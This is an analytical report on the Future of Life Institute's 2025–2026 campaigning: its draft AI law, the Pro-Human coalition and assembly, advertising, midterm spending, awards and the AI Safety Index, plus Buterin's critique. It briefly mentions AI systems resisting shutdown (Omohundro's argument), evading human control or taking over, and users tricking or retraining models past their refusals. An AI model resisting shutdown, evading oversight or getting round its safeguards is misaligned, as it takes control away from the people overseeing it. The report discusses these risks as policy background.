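Members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). FLI's comments on the White House that year were friendlier than its demands might suggest. In April it responded to Trump's remark that AI should have a "kill switch". In May it called a new White House working group on AI a "recognition that Big Tech cannot self-regulate". FLI's president called Trump's June executive order "an important step in the right direction" but added that "voluntary frameworks are not enough".

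FLI was less patient about the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of AI. In February Tegmark said that people's safety and rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy", and asked lawmakers to write the limits into law. This fit FLI's general view that a company's promise is worth little, even when FLI agrees with it.

On November 5, after the midterm elections, FLI's head of US policy, Kleinman (2026), announced in *Statement* that "the pro-human movement is winning". On December 4, FLI published a draft law written by Hamza Chaudhry, who leads its work on AI and national security. The *AI Threat Prevention Act* would require independent safety testing before anyone used or deployed systems that could enable cyberattacks, help build chemical or biological weapons, or evade human control. It would ban the most dangerous systems outright.

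The proposal is close to what Tegmark asked senators for in October 2023. He focused on licensing systems before deployment, while the new draft also covers their use, which could include models that a company keeps for its own staff. That matters more now because some of the strongest models are never released to the public. A member of Congress would have to introduce the draft before it could become law, and any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, would have to be reintroduced in the next one.

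## How has it tried to build a popular movement since late 2025?

For most of its history FLI tried to persuade experts and officials. Since late 2025 it has also tried to win over voters, churches, unions and parents, so that politicians would have something to lose by ignoring it. Clergy and right-wing broadcasters signed its October 2025 statement on superintelligence alongside computer scientists. A closed meeting, an advertising campaign and a large assembly in Washington followed in 2026. FLI has built an unusually broad coalition, but there is little evidence that its campaign changed votes, or that the people it reached care much about superintelligence.

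### The meeting in New Orleans

In January 2026 about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans without knowing who else was coming. Nguyen (2026), in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*, a report for The Verge, described church leaders and conservative academics sitting beside union representatives. Participants told her that Max Tegmark had invited them. He had already tried out the idea at a meeting in Manhattan and had spent months talking to Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers.

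The meeting almost certainly took place in late January 2026. FLI organized it, and FLI's own copy of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, which came out of the meeting, is headed "New Orleans, Jan 26-28, 2026". A blog post from the G20 Interfaith Forum also gives January 2026. Nguyen put the meeting in early January, and The Daily Perspective's *Strange Bedfellows* (2026), an AI-written article based on her report, put it in January 2025.

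FLI invited nobody from the AI industry, whereas company researchers had helped write the Asilomar Principles in 2017. Emilia Javorsky of FLI called this "a very deliberate design choice", because she had seen corporate views take over other conferences. Anthony Aguirre gave Nguyen a political reason for the change, saying that the US government, the one body that could have controlled the companies, was now backing them.

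The guest list was supposed to stay private, but FLI's event page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* includes biographies of many participants. They came from organizations as different as the American Civil Liberties Union, the conservative Heritage Foundation and Steve Bannon's show *War Room*. At least ten worked for FLI. Others came from Encode, PauseAI US, Faith Matters, the Foresight Institute and HITRECORD, all of which FLI has funded, though the largest organizations in the coalition did not depend on its money.

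Even the least popular principle won the support of 94% of the participants, which surprised Joe Allen, a former *War Room* correspondent. But FLI had chosen the guests, left out the companies and prepared a text in advance, which makes the agreement less surprising. The coalition had written the declaration over several workshops and met in New Orleans to ratify it, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026).

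### Who joined, and what they want

FLI published the declaration on March 4. The organizations behind it included the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders, and Progressive Democrats of America, which had urged Bernie Sanders to run for president. Bannon, Susan Rice and Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, endorsed it as individuals.

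The coalition's members all distrust the AI companies. Tegmark told AFP, in *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026), that AI could help humanity flourish but that the current path was a "race to replace". The phrase suits a broad coalition because a teacher can take it to mean chatbots replacing teachers, a pastor can take it to mean artificial friends, and Aguirre can use it to mean machines taking power from people altogether.

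The members' own priorities are further apart. Weingarten's union had written "common sense guardrails" for AI in schools. Alan Minsky, who runs Progressive Democrats of America, spoke mainly about unequal wealth and the psychological effects of life online, though he also criticized AI executives for ignoring the threat to humanity's existence. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute added its own statement to *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, asking for stronger bargaining rights, copyright protection and a say for workers in how employers use AI. The institute did not mention superintelligence, and it urged people to recognize "the limitations that exist for this technology". FLI's case for a prohibition rests on nearly the opposite belief, that AI may soon have very few limitations.

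FLI initially told The Verge that the AFL-CIO had signed, then corrected this to say that only the Tech Institute had. The difference matters because the AFL-CIO is the main federation of American unions and represents millions of workers.

Weingarten explained why such different groups would cooperate. Her union could put only limited pressure on lawmakers by itself, she said, but lawmakers would be nervous if it joined forces with other unions, religious groups and some conservatives. She said "the people have to force the government to do it". Allen was more doubtful about how much FLI could organize, and told the meeting that nobody could engineer a pro-human movement and that FLI could only inspire one.

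### The million signatures

The declaration's website lists 908 individuals and 313 organizations as supporters. Ekō, a group that runs online petitions, says on its petition page, *Pro Human Declaration*, that the coalition wants help "getting one million people to back" the text. The million is a target, and the page shows no running total. FLI's largest verifiable show of public support is still its 2025 statement on superintelligence, which has more than 134,000 signatures.

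Ekō also changed the tone. FLI's text names no company or executive, but on its main page for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, Ekō accuses billionaires "like Elon Musk and Sam Altman" of treating the world as a laboratory and blames AI for higher energy and healthcare bills. The petition may attract people who wouldn't read 33 principles, but conservatives in the coalition might find its wording harder to support.

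The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a separate body with a confusingly similar name, has more than 50 member organizations and lists Aguirre among its co-founders. It coordinates policy and also wants to design alternative AI systems and create demand for them, so its aims go beyond promoting FLI's declaration.

### Protect What's Human

FLI's advertising campaign began on February 9, 2026, between the New Orleans meeting and the publication of the declaration. Hardin (2026), in *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign*, said FLI could spend up to $8 million on it, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. The full $8 million would be 38% more than the $5.8 million FLI spent on all its marketing and communications in 2025. It would come to roughly 27 cents per resident of the five states, which have about 30 million people.

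In *Protect what's human*, Combs described two of the one-minute advertisements. In one, a narrator wonders whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and first dates that shaped their parents, and whether they will be able to think for themselves. The other celebrates the hands that "built America" and ends with a request to regulate AI. The arguments are about childhood, work and national pride, and none of the quoted lines are about extinction or machines escaping control.

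The campaign's best-known spokesperson is Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot. She sued Google and the chatbot company Character.AI, later settled with them, and testified before Congress. Her experience gives her an authority on chatbots that few lobbyists could match, but it concerns an existing product rather than a future superintelligence.

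Hardin said several of the states were considering new AI laws. All five also had Senate elections that November, which probably made them more attractive to FLI. It wanted to show voters where policymakers disagreed with their constituents. A charity may do this in an election year if it does not tell people, directly or indirectly, how to vote.

FLI does not appear to have published any measure of the campaign's effect. It polled likely voters on February 19 and 20, ten days after the launch, but the survey was national and there was no earlier survey with the same questions. A useful test would compare how opinion changed in the five states after the advertisements with how it changed in similar states where FLI did not advertise. FLI could also count how many people contacted a legislator after seeing the advertisements. This evidence would be much more informative than the number of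 views, because most people already favored regulation and the campaign's task was to get them to act on that preference.

### The Pro-Human Assembly

On September 15, 2026, FLI brought the coalition to Washington for the Pro-Human Assembly. FLI says more than 650 leaders and advocates attended the one-day event. According to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage* (2026), the program included the actors Ashley Judd and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, clergy from several denominations, and parents whose children had died by suicide after talking to chatbots.

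The timing helped FLI. Leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI had called for a slowdown days earlier, and President Trump had dismissed the industry's warnings as exaggerated. Republican House Speaker Mike Johnson accepted some guardrails but rejected a moratorium because he thought China would overtake the United States.

Sanders and Bannon both demanded tighter control of AI and attacked the power of the technology industry, but they disagreed about China. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with President Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI development. Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the whole AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party and cut off the party's supply of chips, as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*.

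This disagreement is more serious for FLI than the usual differences within a coalition. Aguirre's plan for limiting AI depends on the United States and China both accepting the limits and letting others check their compliance. Bannon's chip controls could slow China down and might give it a reason to negotiate, but they cannot replace an agreement. The coalition therefore supports prohibiting superintelligence but is divided over the agreement with China that would make a prohibition work worldwide.

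Sanders also said at the event that he would introduce a bill the following week, with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, to ban the development of superintelligence. This was the clearest link between FLI's popular campaign and its original cause. But FLI gave him an audience for a position he already held, since he had long criticized AI companies.

### Did the movement win the midterms?

Two days after the November elections, Kleinman (2026) wrote in *The pro-human movement is winning* that Americans in both Republican and Democratic states had "embraced candidates who ran on regulating AI" and rebuked candidates who took money from Silicon Valley. He did not cite any specific races or polls.

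Most of the political money came from other organizations. Leading the Future was a network of super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as they do not coordinate with them. Its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz are helping lead a $100 million push against tougher AI laws* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) described the network's plans to oppose politicians it saw as holding the industry back. Public First Action and its committees supported tougher AI laws.

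| Group | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FLI's Protect What's Human | Up to $8 million | Public support for regulation |
| Public First Action | More than $80 million raised | Candidates who favor AI safeguards |
| Leading the Future | $100 million at launch | Candidates friendly to the AI industry |

These sums are not directly comparable, because some are budgets and others are money raised, but FLI was clearly a small spender. Public First Action also received $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*. Up to a quarter of the money in the pro-regulation side's main fund therefore came from a Silicon Valley company, which fits awkwardly with Kleinman's account of voters rejecting Silicon Valley's money.

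The results give his claim some support. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI super PACs had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called by November 4. The committees had spent $74.7 million on the races they lost and $28.3 million on those they won. White (2026) noted in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that they had won every race whose outcome was never in doubt. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that the AI super PACs' biggest general-election bet lost, as did most of the Republicans they backed.

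However, White's totals combine AI and crypto spending, and much of the money on the losing side probably came from crypto. By late October, only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes an investigation by The Intercept. They had put far more into the primaries. The investigation itself, Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), reported that the committees changed tactics after meeting opposition from both parties. That change is arguably better evidence for Kleinman's view than the election results, because it suggests that the industry's own strategists saw AI as a political liability.

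However, a candidate who ran on regulating AI lost the most expensive contest over it. Leading the Future and Public First spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI safety law, in the Democratic primary for Congress that Micah Lasher won in June. Bores said, perhaps rightly, that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

Other explanations fit the November results at least as well. Democrats won control of Congress, and the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, so many Republicans backed by AI money would have lost anyway. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credited anger over data centers with shaping key races. Someone who votes against a data center because of noise or electricity bills does not necessarily support licensing AI models, let alone banning superintelligence. Exit polls that asked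 what role AI played in people's votes could help separate these motives, but Kleinman offered none. Although the elections showed that AI companies' money could not reliably buy victories, they did not show that FLI's movement was responsible for the results.

### The cost of breadth

FLI could defend its broad message on practical grounds. Harm to children is happening now, and parents can describe it without explaining how a future machine might behave. Addressing that harm can also lead to rules that apply to more powerful systems. The coalition wants companies to test chatbots before release for their effects on suicidal users, much as drug companies test medicines. A government that set up an agency for this would have staff, legal powers and experience it could later use on dangerous general-purpose models. Laws that make developers liable for a child's death could also make them more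 careful about larger accidents.

But lawmakers can satisfy much of this coalition without addressing superintelligence. The House was due to vote as early as the day of the Assembly on a bill to protect households from the energy costs of data centers, and Florida had agreed to work with FLI on harm from chatbots. Both could be useful, but a company could comply with every such measure and still build a superintelligent system. Superintelligence appears by name in only one of the declaration's 33 principles, while a whole section covers families, children and everyday interactions with chatbots.

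FLI's own polling suggests it had little reason to leave its main concern out of its advertisements, even if the survey's wording inflated the results. In the February survey, 69% of respondents wanted superintelligence prohibited, almost as many as the 73% who wanted children protected from manipulative AI. A stronger reason for the omission is that people can agree with a ban without caring about it, whereas parents and workers already have organizations that will press lawmakers about children and jobs.

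It is still uncertain whether those organizations will also press for a ban. A union or church can easily sign a declaration agreeing "with the spirit" of 33 principles. Lobbying for a bill like the one Sanders and Casar proposed would take staff time and favors that they could otherwise use on school rules or labor contracts, so it would be a much better sign that FLI's allies had taken up its original cause.

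## What do its awards, podcast, contests and company grades do?

FLI also gives an award, produces a podcast and a newsletter, runs creative contests and grades AI companies. The grades, which it calls the AI Safety Index, are probably the most influential of these, since several leading companies now fill in a long questionnaire for them. They are also the easiest to criticize, because FLI is campaigning to stop these companies from building superintelligence.

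### The Future of Life Award

The award honors people who "helped make today dramatically better" but got little recognition at the time, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future of Life Award*. Each winner receives $50,000 from Jaan Tallinn. FLI credits him there as a co-founder of Skype but doesn't mention that he is one of FLI's directors. FLI seems to choose a theme for the year and then look for people who fit it.

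The first award, in 2017, went to Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American ships hunting the submarine B-59 dropped small explosive charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was dangerously hot and out of contact with Moscow, and its captain thought war might already have begun. One crew member said the captain ordered the torpedo made ready. Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, calmed him down, and the submarine surfaced. Veterans disagree about how close the crew came to firing. Arkhipov had died in 1998, so FLI gave the prize to his family.

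In 2018 FLI honored Stanislav Petrov, who in 1983 correctly judged a Soviet satellite warning of American missiles to be a false alarm. Later winners included scientists who helped protect the ozone layer and eight people who studied or publicized nuclear winter, among them Carl Sagan, who was already famous. The 2023 award went to the makers of *WarGames* and *The Day After*, two 1983 films about nuclear war. President Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After* had left him greatly depressed. FLI presumably hopes its own films, such as *Slaughterbots*, will have a similar effect.

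The 2024 Future of Life Award went to James Moor and Batya Friedman, pioneers of computer ethics, and to Steve Omohundro, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Future Of Life Award 2024* (2024). Omohundro argued in 2008 that AI systems with almost any goal would tend to resist being switched off. By 2024, FLI was honoring early work on its own main cause. It does not appear to have announced an award for 2025 or 2026.

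### Podcast and newsletter

The Future of Life Institute has produced more than 140 podcast episodes since 2015 and advertises a rating of 4.8 out of 5 on Apple Podcasts. The rating doesn't measure audience size, and it comes mostly from people who already like the show. Gus Docker has hosted most of the recent episodes, which are typically long interviews with researchers. Most guests appear to share FLI's concern about advanced AI, but in 2020 Lucas Perry, then the host, interviewed Stuart Russell together with the psychologist Steven Pinker, who thinks fears of an AI catastrophe are overblown.

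The newsletter is easier to measure. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety report cards are out. How did the major companies do?*, it had more than 44,000 subscribers in July 2025, having gained roughly 700 a month since the pause letter. It gained more than 2,000 a month over the next year, during which FLI released its superintelligence statement and began its big advertising campaign. FLI's figures don't show how many subscribers open the emails.

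### From good futures to a particular argument

FLI's creative contests have changed more than its other educational work.

| Contest | What entrants had to do | Entries | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldbuilding, 2022 | Imagine a plausible, hopeful world with AGI in 2045 | 144 | Up to $100,000 |
| Superintelligence Imagined, 2024 | Explain superintelligence and how it might threaten humanity | Over 180 | $70,000 |
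| Keep the Future Human, 2025 | Spread the ideas in Anthony Aguirre's essay and motivate action | Not published with the results | Over $100,000 |

In 2022 FLI ran a worldbuilding contest to counter the "overwhelmingly dystopian" futures in the media (Future of Life Institute's *Worldbuilding competition*). *World Builders Put Happy Face On Superintelligent AI* (2022) reported that, according to FLI's Anna Yelizarova, the aim was to give people "something to work toward", not to "push utopia". The article put the prize money at up to $140,000, more than FLI's own figure. Entrants wrote a timeline to 2045, stories about daily life and answers to questions about how their world worked. Researchers from two Cambridge centers won second prize, according to CSER's *FLI Worldbuilding Contest* (2022). FLI later made a podcast series about the eight winning worlds and told listeners that it was "not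 endorsing any one idea".

Two years later, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) ran *Superintelligence Imagined*, a contest that asked entrants to explain the danger of superintelligence. It offered a grand prize of $20,000 and five prizes of $10,000. The grand prize went to *Writing Doom*, a short film by Suzy Shepherd about television writers trying to make a superintelligent villain believable. In the instructions, FLI told entrants that AI researchers saw a 10% chance of "a system of this kind" by 2027. But the researchers' estimate was for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which is a somewhat less demanding standard than superintelligence, which would greatly exceed people at everything.

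The 2025 contest was for digital media that would help the essay's ideas "reach a wider range of people" (*Keep The Future Human Creative Contest*). FLI awarded five grand prizes, ten runner-up prizes and nine special prizes. One grand prize went to Beatrice Malfa and Paolo Tognozzi for a cooperative board game in which two players must find four ways to contain an AGI before six disasters occur (Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*). Another went to Radina Kraeva for a simulation that puts the player in charge of AI policy.

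An entrant in 2022 could have imagined AGI turning out well, but that vision would not suit a contest to promote an essay that argues against building AGI. FLI was still making grants for hopeful visions in 2025, but its own contests now recruit people to make its case. The numbers of entries and prizes measure interest from artists. To find out whether the works changed anyone's mind, FLI would need to follow up with players and viewers.

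### How the AI Safety Index works

FLI published its first set of company grades in December 2024 and its fourth, covering nine companies, in July 2026. It wants to create "reputational pressure" by making safety practices easy to compare, according to its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026).

FLI's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains. They use company documents, research, news reports, standard safety test results and a 35-question survey sent to each company. They pass the evidence to seven outside reviewers, who are volunteers. Each reviewer gives the companies letter grades in the domains they know best. The scale is absolute, so every company could get an A. FLI converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades within each domain and then averages the six domains.

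Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, whether it has four indicators or ten. Within a domain, the reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator.

One indicator is whether a company publishes its system prompts, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user types anything. The Future of Life Institute recorded that Anthropic publishes the prompts for its own apps, though the programmer Simon Willison found that the published text leaves out descriptions of the model's tools. xAI also publishes its prompts, and the other seven companies publish none. Reviewers considered this and nine other indicators, and gave Anthropic a B+ and xAI a D for information sharing.

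The table compares Anthropic's grades in the first and latest editions. The number of indicators is for 2026.

| Domain | What reviewers look at | Indicators | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Tests for dangerous abilities, including by outsiders | 6 | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | Safety test results, privacy, incidents, military use | 9 | B- | B- |
| Safety frameworks | Written limits on risk and how the company enforces them | 4 | D+ | B- |
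| Existential safety | Plans for controlling AI at or above human level | 4 | D+ | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | Company structure, protection of whistleblowers | 4 | C+ | B |
| Information sharing | Published instructions, voluntary commitments, positions on AI laws | 10 | D+ | B+ |

Anthropic improved only in the three domains that depend most on what a company publishes. It made no progress in existential safety, where its D+ tied with OpenAI's for the best grade in 2026. Reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

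### What the grades can show

The overall scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, *AI Safety Index Summer 2025*, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* and the latest edition.

| Company | Dec. 2024 | July 2025 | Dec. 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
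| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |

Small changes in these grades mean very little. FLI appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, and a C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI lost its C+ in 2026 when its score fell by just 0.03. FLI's report gives the company a C in the table and a C+ in the text. If five reviewers grade a domain, one of them could restore OpenAI's C+ by raising a single grade by one full letter. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

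Some large changes in score are also hard to interpret. DeepSeek's score almost tripled in five months and then fell by more than half, which seems too erratic to reflect its safety practices. Comparisons with 2024 are harder still, because FLI has since replaced three of the seven reviewers and dropped some indicators, such as carbon offsets. The broad ranking is more reliable, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the top three places every time, usually by a wide margin.

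eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautioned that the scores do not certify how safely a particular model works in practice. FLI acknowledges a related problem, which is that it relies mainly on public information and must assume that companies' official reports are true. A company with good but secret practices could get the same grade as one with no practices at all. FLI left out spending on protecting models from theft, for instance, because companies rarely disclose it.

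### How companies have responded

In 2024, only xAI and Zhipu AI answered FLI's survey properly. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta referred FLI to material they had already published, and OpenAI refused to take part. In summer 2025, three of seven companies responded, including OpenAI (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Five of eight took part that winter, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI company safety practices fall short of public commitments* (2025). In 2026, five of nine took part, including Meta but not xAI.

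Tegmark told Axios that the higher participation "shows that they care" (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The companies may only want to avoid bad grades, which is how FLI means the index to work. Their answers are useful either way. OpenAI disclosed that outside testing of its model had finished only "after some period of broad internal use", and that it had no written policy requiring it to notify any outside body of serious incidents, though California law now requires such reports.

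Companies' public replies have been less informative. After the December 2025 edition, OpenAI said it "rigorously" tests its models, and xAI sent what looked like an automated message, "Legacy media lies" (The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025)).

Mistral made a more serious objection in 2026, telling Axios that FLI's approach penalizes companies that let customers download and modify their models and add their own safety controls. It also argued that open models prevent a handful of companies from deciding in private what is safe for everyone. The objection is fair for indicators such as whether users can remove a model's safeguards. But Mistral failed five of the six domains, and a company with open models can still publish a safety framework or a whistleblower policy.

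### A campaigner grading its opponents

Axios also noted that FLI has long pushed for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. FLI says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. They may have no conflicts involving the companies, but some have ties to FLI. Sneha Revanur founded Encode, which FLI has funded. Russell, who worked with FLI on *Slaughterbots*, leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which has received large FLI grants. FLI could easily disclose these ties beside the reviewers' biographies.

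Two of the ten information-sharing indicators also reward cooperation with FLI. One is whether the company answered FLI's survey. In the first edition, a company that refused automatically lost one grade step in that domain. The other is whether its leaders or staff signed the 2025 statement on superintelligence. FLI described the statement to reviewers as an open letter supported by a broad coalition, but did not mention that it had organized the letter. Among the nine companies' chief executives, FLI lists only Z.ai's Peng Zhang as having signed.

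The effect on the results is probably small. If reviewers weighted the ten indicators equally, these two would account for about 3% of the overall score, and Z.ai got only a D for information sharing despite doing well on both. The choice of domains matters more. FLI gives existential safety a sixth of the total, much more than someone who thought that risk far-fetched would have given it. But it is reasonable to grade the leading companies on it, because they say they take the risk seriously.

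The grades may also be biased in favor of Anthropic, which has come first in every edition and in which Tallinn is an investor. But outside reviewers set the grades, and the research group SaferAI also ranked Anthropic first in 2025. SaferAI's ranking is only partly independent evidence, because FLI uses its indicators for one of the index's domains. Four months after giving Anthropic the top grade, FLI promoted a statement calling it "not a safe AI company". The two positions are compatible because the top grade was only a C+, and a company can rank first and still do badly.

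It is much harder to tell whether the index has made any company safer. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks before the 2026 edition, but FLI noted that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching. A better test would be whether companies follow recommendations that no law requires. For example, FLI has asked OpenAI to stop its leaders from overruling its Safety Advisory Group, and has asked Anthropic to restore its promise to pause.

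## Was the turn to campaigning a mistake?

Vitalik Buterin, whose gift paid for FLI's expansion, wrote on X on March 13, 2026, that FLI had moved from a broad plan for reducing existential risk to political campaigning, and that campaigning could easily backfire. FLI's leaders think that research alone cannot make AI safe while companies are racing, and that governments have to step in. A third group, mostly allied with the AI industry, thinks rich donors have manufactured the alarm about AI. Buterin and FLI disagree partly about which danger matters most, which no evidence can settle yet, but several of the narrower claims can be checked.

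### Buterin's objection

Buterin wrote the post because people kept connecting him to FLI's policy actions, according to EtherWorld's *Vitalik Addresses Online Claims About His FLI Donation*. He said that in 2021 FLI had shown him a "comprehensive roadmap" covering biotechnology, nuclear weapons and AI. Bitcoinist's *Vitalik Buterin’s SHIB Gift Backfires?* quotes him as saying it also included "pro-peace and pro-epistemics" work. By "pro-epistemics" he meant helping people find the truth when others are trying to mislead them. FLI then went through what he called "an internal pivot" and made "cultural and political action" its primary method. He had raised his concerns with FLI several times before going public, according to MEXC's *Shiba Inu’s shib created a $1 billion AI war chest*, a repost of a CoinDesk story.

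Vitalik Buterin's general worry was about "large-scale coordinated political action with big money pools". CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s Push on AI Safety* reports that he thought such action could provoke opposition and produce solutions that are "both authoritarian and fragile", whatever its organizers wanted.

Biosafety was his main example. He said FLI's primary approach was to put safeguards into AI models and machines that make genetic material, so that they refuse dangerous requests. But users can trick a model into answering, and anyone with their own copy can retrain it until it stops refusing. Buterin thought a government relying on such safeguards would be tempted to ban open-source AI, which anyone can download and change. It might then back "one good-guy AI company" and keep everyone else from catching up. He also pointed out that governments tend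 to exempt national security agencies from rules on dangerous technology, although those agencies are often a source of the danger.

He was nonetheless "heartened" by the Pro-Human AI Declaration and welcomed FLI's research on preventing concentrations of power. His approval of the declaration is a little odd, because it is one of FLI's clearest examples of cultural and political action. He seems to object less to campaigning itself than to the demands well-funded campaigns end up making.

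### Was FLI bound by the roadmap?

FLI calls the gift unconditional, and Buterin does not appear to have claimed otherwise. A charity can normally spend such a gift on any part of its mission. In most US states, a charity's written appeal can form part of a gift's terms, so the roadmap might have mattered legally if it had promised particular uses, which a general plan would rarely do.

Buterin has a better moral claim, since the roadmap helped persuade him to give. How much better depends on what the roadmap said, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not seem to have published it. In June 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grants program made possible by Buterin and "the Shiba Inu community". That was less than 4% of the gift's recorded value, so outsiders learned little from the announcement about plans for the rest.

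Several facts weaken his complaint. FLI was already lobbying before 2021, so the "pivot" was more an expansion of its campaigning than the start of it. It also kept parts of the roadmap, including $3 million for research on nuclear war and $8.3 million for a charity that tries to improve the news. And Buterin expected FLI to get at most $25 million for its tokens, so the roadmap is little guide to how FLI should spend twenty times that amount.

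FLI still owed him an honest account of what it was doing, though not a veto, and the two sides evidently talked. If a donor could steer FLI years after an unconditional gift, it would also look much more like the donor-run network its critics describe.

### What Buterin would fund instead

Buterin's alternative, "d/acc" (defensive acceleration), is to speed up technologies that protect people and publish the designs so that everyone can use them. MEXC's *Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From FLI’s AI Strategy* (2026) lists air filtration, early detection of pandemics and secure computer hardware as examples. Buterin had recently put about $40 million into such work, close to what FLI spent in 2025.

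A guard on a synthesis machine helps against an engineered virus only if the person making the virus uses a machine that has one and cannot get around it. Clean air in schools, offices and trains would slow the virus no matter who made it, and would also slow the flu. Nobody has to decide who may own which machine, so this defense creates no new authority that someone could abuse. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, Buterin argued that people in places that are easy to defend, such as islands and mountains, tended to develop freer societies than people on the open steppe, and that defensive technology could make the whole world more like the mountains.

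Buterin's approach looks weakest against AI that improves itself. The interview also covered the possibility that one developer finds an improvement, uses it to find all the others before anyone else, and takes over everything. Air filters and secure chips would do little against a system that could outthink all the defenders, and FLI's proposed prohibition is meant for this case. There is therefore good reason to prefer Buterin's approach if the main fear is many people misusing AI, and FLI's if it is one uncontrollable system.

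Defensive technology also needs political support. Landlords have little reason to pay for clean air that mostly protects other people, so widespread air cleaning would probably require building codes or public money. Secure hardware could serve FLI's plans too, since FLI wants chips that can show whether a country is complying with limits on computation.

### FLI's reasons for campaigning

FLI did not immediately reply to CoinDesk's questions, but Buterin reported its justification, that AGI is coming fast and FLI has to counter the lobbying budgets of large AI companies. FLI's leaders have made similar arguments, though FLI does not appear to have published a single account of when and why it changed strategy. Anthony Aguirre wrote in 2024, a year after the pause letter, that the companies had sped up and that safety would have to be imposed from outside. In 2026 he added that the US government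 was now backing the companies. Emilia Javorsky rejected the view that AI is "just another tech issue" that lawmakers have time to deal with, saying "we really don't" (quoted in Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley*).

According to *The Influence Machine*, technology companies with major AI operations spent over $100 million on federal lobbying in 2025, passing that mark for the first time. Political committees on the safety side had disclosed about $5.5 million in spending. The gap was large, although the two figures measure different things and the companies also lobby on matters other than AI.

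It is less clear that advertising is the right response. IBM's chief lobbyist, Christopher Padilla, said his side succeeded because the safety lobby had "fewer ties in the nation's capital" and knew less about how Washington works. If he is right, FLI would gain more from a few experienced lobbyists than from millions of dollars of advertising. FLI has hired some, but tax law caps its lobbying. The law does not cap advertisements that name no legislation, which pushes a rich charity towards them.

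Javorsky's point about time has held up well, since AI now writes most of the code at Anthropic. But short timelines are also a problem for campaigners. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 without agreeing on a treaty, and a popular movement takes years to build. FLI's argument works only if politics can move faster than research. That does happen, usually after a shock. A campaign that already has a draft law and allies in Congress would then be much better placed than one starting from nothing.

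FLI's best argument is that competition discourages companies from adopting safety measures that slow them down. If researchers find a way to make models safer without adding expense or delay, every company will probably use it. If it adds a six-month delay, a company that uses it may lose its lead to one that doesn't. On this argument, companies will drop burdensome promises as competition grows, and in February 2026 Anthropic did drop its commitments to pause unilaterally. That is good evidence that safety needs binding rules, though it does not show that FLI can get them.

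The rules also depend on unfinished research, such as research on how to verify limits on computation or prove that a large model is safe. Yet technical AI research probably received only about 6% of FLI's itemized grants in 2024.

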